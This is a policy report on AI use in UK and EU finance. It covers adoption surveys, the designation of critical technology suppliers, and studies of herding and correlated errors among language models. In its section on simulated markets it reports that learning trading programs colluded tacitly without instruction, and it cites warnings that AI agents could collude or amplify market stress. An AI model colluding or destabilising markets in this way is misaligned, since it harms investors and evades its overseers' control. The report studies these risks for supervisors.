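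Officials rely on these ratings. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told a UK Parliament committee that firms had identified roughly 70% of their AI workloads as low materiality, and said this suggested they were largely using AI for less important work. In the 2024 survey, firms rated 62% of all systems, and 71% of those using foundation models, as low materiality. Even if these figures are accurate, they may give little reassurance, because the few important systems matter most in a crisis.

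Selection bias is a further problem. In 2022, about 41 of the 71 respondents used machine learning, and another 97 firms did not reply. The true rate among the firms contacted could therefore be anywhere from 24%, if none of those 97 used it, to 82%, if all of them did. The reported 58% is a reasonable guess, but the data alone cannot narrow the range. Firms that use AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, as the 2022 report recognised. The range cannot be calculated for 2026, because that survey was an open invitation and there is no list of firms that declined.

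Counting systems gives a few large firms much of the influence over the results. In 2026, ten firms reported 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the respondents reported ten systems or fewer. The third-party share of all systems rose by six percentage points between 2024 and 2026. A 14-point rise at firms with 43% of the systems would produce that increase even if the share at the other firms stayed the same. The increase could also occur if those large firms changed how they counted their systems, and a member of the AI Consortium observed that firms define AI use cases inconsistently.

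A count of systems is also a poor measure of exposure. An assistant that 40,000 employees use all day may count as one system, and so may a tool that three analysts open once a month. A supervisor would find it more useful to know how many payments or loan decisions pass through each system, and how long the firm could manage without it.

Finally, two years is a long time between surveys. The 2024 report gave figures for automated decision-making but not for AI agents, and by the next survey most of the firms asked had deployed agents. The Bank can question firms more often. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE Systemic Risk Survey results H1 2026* (2026) described a separate survey that the Bank runs twice a year. At the start of 2026, 57 firms answered it, a response rate of 66%. But firms answer that survey with opinions about risks to the financial system, which take much less work to provide than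 an inventory of AI systems.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge by Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. A short annual update from the largest firms would strengthen the Bank's case. If the authorities also published separate results for firms that had answered the survey twice, readers could tell real changes from changes in who replied.

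### Surveys in other countries

The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed both financial firms and regulators. It found that 81% of the firms were adopting AI at some level, and that 40% of industry respondents had reached an advanced stage of adoption, compared with 20% of regulators. Fintech companies were ahead of established institutions, and no small fintech company answered the UK survey in 2022, so that survey may have missed some of the heaviest users.

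The UK results are anonymous and combined, so the public knows that three model suppliers had 44% of mentions in 2024 but not which suppliers they were. A supervisor would want to know which companies supply the high-materiality systems, and the UK authorities could find out privately by asking firms to name the supplier of each one.

The Swiss regulator found in 2024 that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. A count of systems can also hide this pattern. In a hypothetical sector, 90 small firms have five AI systems each, all third-party, and ten large firms have 100 each, a fifth of them third-party. Only about 45% of the systems are third-party, even though 90% of the firms buy all their AI from outside suppliers.

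Alongside the survey, Wraight reported an argument from techUK, a trade body for technology companies, that UK finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. Large banks may have both, but a small firm that buys all its AI and has nobody who could rebuild it probably has less of each.

### What a survey of AI developers' customers would add

Few of the UK survey's questions are specific to finance, so a government could put similar ones to hospitals, power companies and software firms that use frontier models. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade already asks businesses across the economy some similar questions about how often they use AI, how much they spend on it and how important the tools are to them (*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026).

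A frontier AI developer can disclose its revenue, its outages, how heavily customers use its models and the results of its own safety tests, but it usually cannot say what would happen if a customer lost access. For example, two hospitals might send a model similar amounts of text, though one uses it to tidy up letters and the other to decide which patients to see first. If a hospital uses the model through a cloud company or as part of another product, the developer may not even know. Only the hospital can say what would stop without the model, how soon, and whether its staff have ever practised working without it.

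Customers also see failures that the developer never hears about. A company whose AI agent deletes some files may restore them and tell nobody. If ten companies have the same problem after a model update, each may blame its own software. An authority that surveyed all ten in confidence could spot the pattern and ask whether the developer had warned them about the update.

A survey could also reveal what developers decline to tell their customers. In the UK survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. A government running a similar survey could ask such respondents what information they had requested and not received. Developers are unlikely to publish a list of the requests they declined, and the answers would help the government decide what to make them disclose.

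To be useful for this purpose, the survey would have to improve on the UK design by collecting the names of suppliers, randomly sampling ordinary customers, and requiring answers from the organisations whose failure would do the most harm. It should also ask how many hours each important service could run without the model, because a number is easier to check and compare than a rating of high, medium or low.

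Even then, customers could report only what they can see, which does not include unreleased models or how well the developer protects its models. Although financial firms employ people to test models, only 24% say they have deep knowledge of the AI they buy. Most hospitals and power companies probably know less, so an authority that wanted to know how a model was trained or what went wrong in testing would have to ask the developer.

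## Direct oversight of technology suppliers in the UK and EU

The UK and the European Union have recently given financial supervisors the legal power to demand answers directly from some technology suppliers, and not just from the suppliers' customers. These suppliers are not financial firms and need no licence to sell to banks. The EU named 19 suppliers in November 2025, and the UK had named nine by the end of November 2026. Neither list includes a standalone AI developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic whose main business is building AI models.

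### How the UK regime came about

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring firms' reliance on shared suppliers in 2017. By 2021 it had concluded that relying on a few cloud companies and other providers could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024).

Until then, supervisors had overseen suppliers indirectly, by requiring banks to vet them and plan for outages. But a small lender has little chance of changing how Amazon runs its data centres, and even a large bank sees only its own contract. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) argued that some suppliers can become so critical that no single firm can adequately monitor or manage the risk they pose to the system.

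The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, proposed a new regime in *Critical third parties to the finance sector* in June 2022. Parliament created it in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules applied to nobody for the next 18 months because the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms in October 2025. Three months later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had made no progress on designating a major cloud or AI provider, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury made the first designations in July 2026, nine years after the monitoring began.

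### The legal test and who applies it

Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them. A supplier with thousands of customers would therefore fail the test if all those customers could easily manage without it.

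The Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, usually start the process. They first look at concentration, counting the firms that use a supplier and giving weight to those that are systemically important.

The regulators then assess materiality by working out how, and how fast, a disruption would spread from firm to firm. They consider firms' own ratings but do not have to agree with them. This partly solves the problem of forty banks each rating a shared payment-screening product as medium, because the regulators can rate the combined effect themselves.

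Finally, the regulators consider anything else that would make a supplier's failure worse. There may be no alternative supplier, or the alternatives may lack the capacity to take on all its customers at once, and switching may be slow or risky. A supplier with direct access to firms' data or systems is also more dangerous, because an attacker could reach many firms through it. The regulators generally leave out suppliers that another authority already oversees for the resilience of the same services.

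If the regulators recommend designating a supplier, the Treasury writes to the supplier and usually gives it three months to respond. The Treasury expects to decide within another three months. It can also designate a supplier that the regulators have not recommended, and Parliament does not debate or vote on the decision. The regulators are interested in particular services, but the Treasury designates a legal entity and tells it which of its services count as systemic. The Treasury can later remove a designation by a similar process.

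### Duties, powers and limits

Designated suppliers have duties in five main areas:

- They map the resources, outside companies and connections on which their systemic services depend.
- They test whether they could keep each service within a maximum tolerable level of disruption in severe but plausible scenarios.
- They practise their response to an incident, with a representative sample of customers, within a year of designation and every two years after that.
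- They report serious incidents in phases, as described in Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, so that regulators hear about a problem before anyone fully understands it.
- They assess their own compliance in writing every year, after an interim version that gives the regulators a first impression.

They must also manage cyber risks and changes to their services, and plan for how customers would cope if a service ended for good.

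The self-assessment has the same weakness as a bank's rating of its own AI systems, because the company that writes it has an interest in the result. The regulators insist that self-assessment "does not mean self-regulation". They can compare it with test results, examine a subject in depth, or require a report from an outside expert. They can also ask for audit reports, papers from internal committees and records of near misses. Once a year they write to each supplier about the risks that most concern them and the changes they expect. A supplier may disagree, but the regulators warn that it should not treat the discussion as a negotiation.

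According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the regulators can make rules for designated suppliers, gather information from them and take enforcement action. The Act also lets them give a supplier directions and, if it breaks the rules, restrict or forbid its services to financial firms. That last power would be hard to use on a large cloud company, because cutting banks off from it would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

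The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) distinguishes designation from authorisation and says oversight covers only the resilience of a supplier's services to UK financial firms. Amazon, for example, does not need the Bank's permission to launch a product or appoint a chief executive. Almost all the rules apply only to systemic services, although suppliers have a broader duty to be open with the regulators. Banks remain responsible for choosing and managing their suppliers.

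As an exception, the regulators may ask a designated supplier about a service that is not yet systemic but could become so through rapid adoption. They could therefore question a cloud company about a new AI product well before banks came to depend on it.

### The nine designated suppliers

The Treasury named the first four suppliers in its press release *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). It announced five more on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

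| Designated entity | Announced | Best known to financial firms for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | July 2026 | Cloud computing and office software |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | July 2026 | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | November 2026 | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments |
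| Bloomberg L.P. | November 2026 | Market data and trading terminals |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | November 2026 | Payment software |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | November 2026 | Processing trades and investor documents |
| Form3 UK Limited | November 2026 | Payment processing |

The November group shows more clearly how an AI developer might qualify. BlackRock is known for managing money, but it also supplies software that other institutions use to manage theirs. Form3 is much smaller than Amazon, so a small supplier can evidently qualify if enough payments run through it. According to Wraight, Form3 runs its services on several clouds at once, which should protect its customers if one cloud fails. The Treasury included the company despite this precaution.

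The nine suppliers may soon have to pay for their own oversight. On 24 November the three regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They asked about the principles for charging, the fee model, what to base fees on and how to calculate them. They also asked designated suppliers, and any others that think they are likely to be designated, how much they earn from systemic services, which suggests that the regulators are considering fees linked to that income.

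The choice between equal and proportional fees could matter considerably to a small supplier. Suppose overseeing two suppliers costs £10 million a year, and one earns £900 million from systemic services while the other earns £100 million. Equal fees of £5 million would take about 0.6% of the first supplier's income and 5% of the second's. Fees in proportion to income would take 1% from each. But an AI developer that earned little from UK banks would then pay little, even if the regulators needed many hours to understand its unfamiliar technology. The cloud companies would cover most of the cost.

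When the regulators consulted on the original rules, they received 62 responses. Suppliers generally wanted to limit compliance costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives supervisors better data on suppliers. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their contracts for information and communication technology. The registers show which services support critical or important functions, and list important subcontractors for those services. The UK has relied on one-off requests for similar data. Its rules on reporting incidents and suppliers take effect on 18 March 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026).

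Three EU authorities, for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. Article 31 of DORA gives them four criteria:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of its customers and their assets
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
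- how hard the supplier would be to replace

These criteria are close to the FSB's tests of criticality, concentration and substitutability. A supplier has six weeks to object before the authorities make a final decision. It can also ask to be designated, perhaps to reassure customers.

HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* reported that the 19 companies on the first list provide services ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The list includes Bloomberg and the four cloud groups that the UK later designated, along with telecoms companies and IT consultancies. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year.

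The list does not cover every supplier that many financial firms depend on. In the month the EU published it, a faulty configuration change at Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects web traffic, caused an outage of several hours. A-Team Insight, which covers financial technology, reported downtime at several online brokers and trading platforms, and noted that providers like Cloudflare were outside the EU's definition of critical. A register can miss such a provider if banks depend on it mainly through other suppliers' websites.

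One of the three EU authorities acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. A joint examination team supports the lead overseer, with staff from the EU authorities and from the national supervisors whose banks use the supplier. The team can request documents, interview staff and inspect premises. Pooling staff makes sense because 27 national supervisors could otherwise ask the same cloud company the same questions, and few could hire enough engineers to judge the answers.

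DORA's fines are meant to make suppliers cooperate. If a supplier refuses to provide information, admit inspectors or report on what it has done about a recommendation, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could be fined up to €1 million a day. Over six months, that would total a little over €180 million, about half a percent of its annual turnover.

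A supplier that rejects a recommendation and explains why does not have to pay a penalty. The overseer can publicize the refusal, and as a last resort national supervisors can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. As in the UK, the strongest measure could hurt the banks as much as the supplier.

British and EU supervisors have signed an agreement to share information on the suppliers they both oversee. Bloomberg's European director responded to the UK designation by calling for "a coherent global approach", which could spare suppliers from running much the same test for several authorities.

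### Bank service providers in the United States

Since 1962, US federal banking agencies have had a different kind of power, which does not depend on designating a supplier. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can regulate and examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. These services include bookkeeping, accounting, statistical work and similar functions. The bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or starting to use the service, whichever comes first. In principle, examiners could look at an AI company that processed loan records for one small bank, although it is less clear that simply renting out a general-purpose model counts as a covered service. The Act's main weakness for monitoring systemic risk is that it does not require anyone to decide which suppliers matter most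 to the financial system.

### Could an AI developer be designated?

Neither system excludes AI developers. During its inquiry, the Treasury Committee wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI and four large technology companies to ask what designation would mean for them, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK Treasury Committee challenges industry giants over AI for financial services roles*. The Bank and the FCA had already told the committee that some AI providers could be designated. After the July announcement, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said there "may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms.

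The case for treating a developer as critical would depend on what banks use its models for. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer supplies writing and coding assistants to 150 financial firms. A second supplies only six banks, but these handle most of the country's retail payments, and its model decides whether to release payments that fraud checks have held up. If the first developer goes offline, many people work more slowly. If the second goes offline, bank staff have to review the held payments themselves. They can review 20,000 of the 200,000 held each day, so the backlog grows by 180,000 a day. If connecting and testing another model takes two weeks, the backlog reaches about 2.5 million payments, including some wages and house purchases. The case for treating the second developer as critical is therefore far stronger, despite its smaller number of customers.

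To make that case about a real company, regulators would need to know which important services rely on its models, how long each bank could continue without those models, and whether the bank had ever tried to switch. They would also need to know whether rival developers had enough computing power to serve all the banks at once.

The public evidence falls well short of this. Wraight's figure for the third-party share of high-materiality systems does not show how many of those systems used the same developer's model. Few firms in the UK survey were using agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments. A standalone developer might already meet the legal test, but published data are not enough to show it.

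A developer could argue that the UK test does not apply to it if banks get its models only through a cloud company, because the test concerns services that a supplier provides to financial firms. The regulators would then have to rely on the cloud company, which must map and manage its own important suppliers. EU authorities could cover such a developer more easily, because DORA's criteria explicitly include indirect reliance through subcontractors. In the UK, the Treasury would also have to designate the right legal entity. The subsidiary that signs contracts with British banks may not be the company that trains the models, and the regulators would need information from both.

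Designation would let regulators ask a developer about several things that banks struggle to check, including which clouds and data centres it depends on, how it protects customers' data, and whether it could keep serving banks if it ran short of computing power or money. The rules on changes might be the most useful. Developers often update their models and retire old ones, and the replacement may behave differently from the version a bank tested. A designated developer would have to assess the risks of such a change to its systemic services, and regulators could ask to see the assessment.

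Supervisors would have much less power over the other dangers of frontier models. The regime would not let them decide whether a developer should train or release a model, or require the developer to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. It would not cover an unreleased model used only by the developer's own staff, unless that model affected services to the financial sector.

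Herding would mostly fall outside this oversight too. A credit model that led many banks into the same lending mistake would stay online, meet its performance targets and cause no reportable incident. But if an update made a fraud model release obviously fraudulent payments, regulators could reasonably call that a failure of the service.

Some designated cloud companies also develop or sell AI models. Google trains frontier models and sells them through its cloud business, and Google Cloud EMEA is designated in both systems. Amazon and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their cloud businesses. UK regulators can already ask all three companies about AI services that financial firms are adopting quickly. They have no such relationship with a standalone developer that sells directly to the same banks. Two banks could therefore use equally capable models for the same task, but only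 one of the suppliers would have to answer the regulators' questions.

### Whether to designate early

The main argument for designating a developer early is that designation is slow and adoption can be fast. If the regulators recommended a developer in April 2027, the Treasury might designate it in October, and the first incident exercise might not take place until October 2028. AI agents became common in UK finance within the two years between one survey and the next. According to HSF Kramer, the independent Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, forecasts that much of the critical infrastructure of financial services will run on AI by 2030. Early designation would also let developers build in backups and notice periods before banks came to rely on systems without them. If the regulators proved wrong about a company, the Treasury could remove its designation.

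The Treasury cannot designate a company merely because it may become important later. The test is what would happen if the company's existing services failed, and a developer whose outage would only inconvenience banks could challenge the decision. A leading model supplier may also lose its customers before the process ends. The Treasury has promised to designate only a small number of suppliers, and the regulators have not yet overseen any of the current nine for a full year.

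Designation could increase concentration. The Treasury says designation implies no judgement about a supplier's quality or security, but a cautious bank might still prefer a supplier that the Bank of England oversees, particularly if it has to justify the choice to its own examiner. If enough banks did this, designation would send more business to a company whose failure already worried regulators. A smaller developer could also find the compliance costs harder to afford than Google would.

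On the evidence published so far, the objections are stronger for any standalone developer, but they don't justify waiting for the next survey. The regulators could ask the largest banks now which developers' models support their payment, trading and lending operations, and how long the banks could manage without those models. They could repeat these questions when the new supplier reports arrive in 2027. If several large banks answered that losing the same developer's model would stop payments for longer than the financial system could tolerate, the Treasury would have the evidence the Act requires. It should not then let another 18 months pass without applying the rules to any supplier.

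## Tests of whether AI models make markets move together

Supplier oversight does little to prevent herding, a danger that financial authorities have warned about for several years. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models cause it, mostly by having language models trade in simulated markets. Their results seem to conflict because the models copy other traders less than people do but make many of the same mistakes as each other.

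### How the argument developed

Gary Gensler, who became chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, and Lily Bailey made an early version of the argument in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020). They argued that widespread use of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, in finance could make firms more uniform and more closely connected. They also thought that existing regulation, from an earlier era of data analysis, would probably be inadequate.

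IOSCO's March 2025 report on AI in capital markets listed concentration and dependence on outside suppliers as one of the most commonly cited risks. The others were malicious use, problems with models and data, and how people interact with AI systems.

A month later, the Bank of England warned that similar models could worsen forced sales by funds that have borrowed to invest. The International Monetary Fund had asked people in the industry what could go wrong if generative AI spread through capital markets, and they most often named the risk of herding and market concentration.

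Two of the Bank's other concerns apply even if models differ. A trading model might learn that it makes more money in turbulent markets, and then trade in ways that make them more turbulent. Models might also learn to collude without their managers intending it or noticing. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had raised the possibility of collusion in a 2024 speech about "deep trading agents". According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

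The Bank also thought that better use of data could help funds manage their risks, so that falling prices would force fewer of them to sell. Drawing on Hall's speech, it concluded that a market full of autonomous AI traders might take in new information more efficiently than one of human traders, but withstand shocks less well.

Officials have since become more worried. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Thirteen months later, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease with which investors can buy or sell without moving the price much (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

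### The Bank of England's November 2026 analysis of agents

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, extended the herding argument to AI agents. The Financial Policy Committee said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics" (the effects of many agents reacting to one another). It also said that common technologies and providers were making the financial system more interconnected.

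The committee considered what would happen if agents at different institutions responded to similar information. It concluded that agents could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

Suppose a million people at the same bank each have an AI agent that manages £10,000 of savings, and a plausible rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. Moving the money is a sensible precaution for each customer. If customers had to hear the rumour and move the money themselves, the withdrawals might take days, giving the bank time to borrow or disprove the rumour. The agents could withdraw all £10 billion before the bank's managers had met. None of the agents would need to be a trading model, so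 a supervisor who looked for herding only in financial markets would miss the danger.

The committee thought firms still made limited use of agents in important financial functions, which fits the UK survey's finding that few firms let them trade. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

Funds can also herd without AI. The Bank's report noted that many hedge funds were using borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds, and that sales by these funds had contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs. Researchers therefore need to find out whether AI makes firms trade more alike than they already do.

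### Why shared errors do not cancel out

A market can be fairly accurate even if every firm in it is often wrong, because guesses that are too high and too low offset each other. A simple formula shows how much of this offsetting remains when firms' errors are correlated.

Suppose N firms each estimate the value of the same bond. Each firm's errors average zero over time and have variance s², the average of their squares. Let r be the correlation between any two firms' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the firms always make the same error. The price depends roughly on the firms' average estimate, so the average error matters most for the market.

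The variance of the sum of the errors has two parts. The N individual variances add up to Ns². Each firm can also be paired with N − 1 others, which gives N(N − 1) pairs if each is counted in both directions, and each pair adds rs². Averaging divides the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

Variance of the average error = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The table shows results for 20 firms with s² = 1. The last column shows how many firms with unrelated errors would have an equally accurate average.

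| Correlation (r) | Variance of the average error | Equivalent number of independent firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 1.9 |
| 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, twenty firms are about as good as two independent ones. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the variance can never fall below rs², which here is 0.5s². With a thousand firms it would still be 0.5005s². A supervisor who judged a market's diversity by counting competitors could therefore greatly overestimate it.

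The formula also shows why firms might choose a shared model even if it makes the market less accurate. Suppose twenty banks each use their own model, with s² = 1 and r = 0.2, so the variance of the average error is 0.24. A vendor then offers a better model that cuts each bank's error variance to 0.6 but raises the correlation to 0.77. Every bank that judges the model by its own results should buy it. If they all do, the variance of the average error nearly doubles, to 0.47.

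In practice, r may change with market conditions, and some firms matter more than others. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the firms share, which averaging cannot reduce. It gives only the size of the error, but the damage depends on what firms do next. A mispriced bond may do little harm until funds that borrowed to buy it have to sell.

### How similar the models' errors are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured r directly. Spiro asked three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not.

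The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The models might have learned some of the answers in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the questions on which all three were extremely confident and right, and the average was 0.78. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, asking all three models is worth about as much as asking 1.2 independent ones. All three also tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen, a shared bias that would remain even if r were zero.

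The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Suppose two models both correctly give an event a 30% chance. If it happens, both have an error of −0.7, and if it does not, both have an error of 0.3. Their errors match perfectly even though neither model made a mistake, because both forecast the same unpredictable event. Human forecasters answering the same 568 questions would have faced the same events, so their errors might also have correlated at more than 0.3.

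Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by using questions with known answers. They examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, focusing on cases where two models were both wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. These are rates of agreement, so they cannot be used as r in the formula, but they are strong evidence that models tend to make the same mistakes.

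Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the overlap between accurate models, since two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as making the same error. But if the pattern is real, banks that each choose the best model on the market will make increasingly similar mistakes, whichever developer they buy from.

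Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to screen job applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the share was about 20%. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of these applicants too, as unsuitable. Lending could work similarly, in that a borrower whom one bank's model underrates might gain little by applying to nineteen others.

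Shared errors move a market only if people or programs act on them. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters on Metaculus had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because they were moving towards the true outcomes. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, whereas an inexperienced investor might do so.

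### Whether language models follow the crowd

Economists usually study a different kind of herding, in which people ignore what they know and copy others. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth £100 or nothing, and each trader gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. The traders act in turn and can see what the earlier ones did. If the price stays at £50 and the first two traders buy on favourable tips, the third should buy even with an unfavourable one, because two favourable tips and one unfavourable tip leave a 70% chance that the share is worth £100. The fourth trader and everyone after that are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. If the share is worthless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two tips are both wrong and every trader buys it.

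Traders have no reason to copy each other if the price responds to trading. After two purchases, a dealer who understood the tips would charge about £84 for the share. A trader with a bad tip would value it at £70, so should sell.

Hansen and Lee (2025) ran classic experiments of this kind on language models in a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) compares the models' results with those of financial professionals in one of the original experiments. The models followed their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, while the professionals did so in 46% to 51%. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. The shares do not add up to 100% because a trader who ignores private information can also stay out of the market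 or bet against the crowd.

Hansen and Lee concluded that AI-powered investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But the researchers also got the models to herd by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit in situations where following the crowd was the best choice. They noted that such herding could still affect financial stability. A fund manager would presumably tell an agent to make money, so the instructions that produced herding may be closer to real use than those that prevented it.

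The results are compatible with the evidence of shared errors because the experiments gave each trader a separate tip. Following private information protects a market only when that information differs between traders. In a real market, twenty funds might ask the same model what a central bank's announcement means for bond prices. If the model's answer is wrong, all twenty get the same bad tip and can sell together even if they ignore one another.

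Suppose a model misreads 10% of announcements. If each of the twenty funds used a different model with that error rate, and the models' errors were unrelated, an average of two funds would misread each announcement, and the chance that more than half would misread it would be less than one in a million. If all twenty used the same model, the average would still be two, but the chance that all twenty would misread an announcement would be 10%. An examiner who tested the model at any one fund would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

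### Bubbles and collusion in simulated markets

Other researchers have let language models set prices by trading with each other. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues adapted a well-known experiment in which people trade an asset whose true value they know. Human participants tend to push the price far above that value before it crashes. The researchers ran some markets in which every trader was the same model and others in which different models competed.

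*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), a version of the study, reports that prices mostly stayed close to the true value. GPT-3.5 pushed prices up without a clear crash, and Mistral and Grok 2 produced modest rises, but these effects were weaker than in most human markets. Most of the models predicted prices better than people did.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) found much less stability. It tested 15 language models, first in markets where every trader used the same model, then in mixed markets. Behaviour varied widely between models. Mixed markets could behave very differently from one another without any outside shock, and agents that made more money could also make prices more volatile. The last result is especially relevant to supervisors, because a fund would see nothing wrong with an agent that was earning good profits.

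Using different models in a market should lower r, but this diversity doesn't always help, because the models still react to each other. For example, if one model buys whenever prices rise and another learns to buy just ahead of it, they can drive up a price that neither would have moved far alone.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied collusion among simpler programs that learned to trade by trial and error. The programs had information about an asset's value that the rest of the market lacked. Competing traders with such information normally buy or sell heavily until the price reflects it, which uses up most of the profit. The programs learned to hold back, so they all earned more than they would have under competition. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

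The researchers identified two ways in which this happened. In some markets, the programs learned to trade cautiously as long as the price suggested that the others were doing the same, and to trade aggressively otherwise. The threat of a costly round of aggressive trading kept all of them cautious. In noisier markets, the cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. A program that lost money by chance when trading aggressively would stop using that strategy, so it never learned that the loss was bad luck. A program that got lucky kept using the strategy and eventually learned its true value. Because all the programs made the same kind of mistake, they all became too cautious.

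The second mechanism would be particularly hard to prosecute. Laws against market manipulation usually require intent or an agreement, and this mechanism involves only a shared fault in the software. A supervisor might still detect the effect, since prices would respond too slowly to information, but proving which firms caused it would be much harder.

### ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment

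Most of the evidence comes from simulations. An exception is the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that the FSB cited as an example of how researchers could look for herding. It used ChatGPT outages, which interrupt investors' access mostly for reasons unrelated to the stock market. If trading changes whenever the service goes down, investors are probably using it.

The researchers found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies with recent news. Price movements also became smaller. This suggests that a significant number of investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news and that their trades affected prices.

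Lower volume does not show that those investors had been herding, because an outage would reduce trading by the same amount whether all of them had planned to buy or half had planned to buy and half to sell. To detect herding, researchers could check whether trades are more evenly split between buyers and sellers during an outage than just before it. They could do this for any popular model whose developer publishes accurate outage times.

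### What laboratory markets leave out

None of the simulations closely resembles a financial crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more under stress, when herding does the most damage. The paper's argument about systemic risk depends on the assumption that they do.

AI models might make markets move together. The Bank of England noted in 2025 that neural networks can behave unexpectedly in market conditions unlike those in their training data. If several funds trained their models on data from the same calm decade, the models could all fail at the same time. But if they fail unpredictably, their errors may not all be in the same direction.

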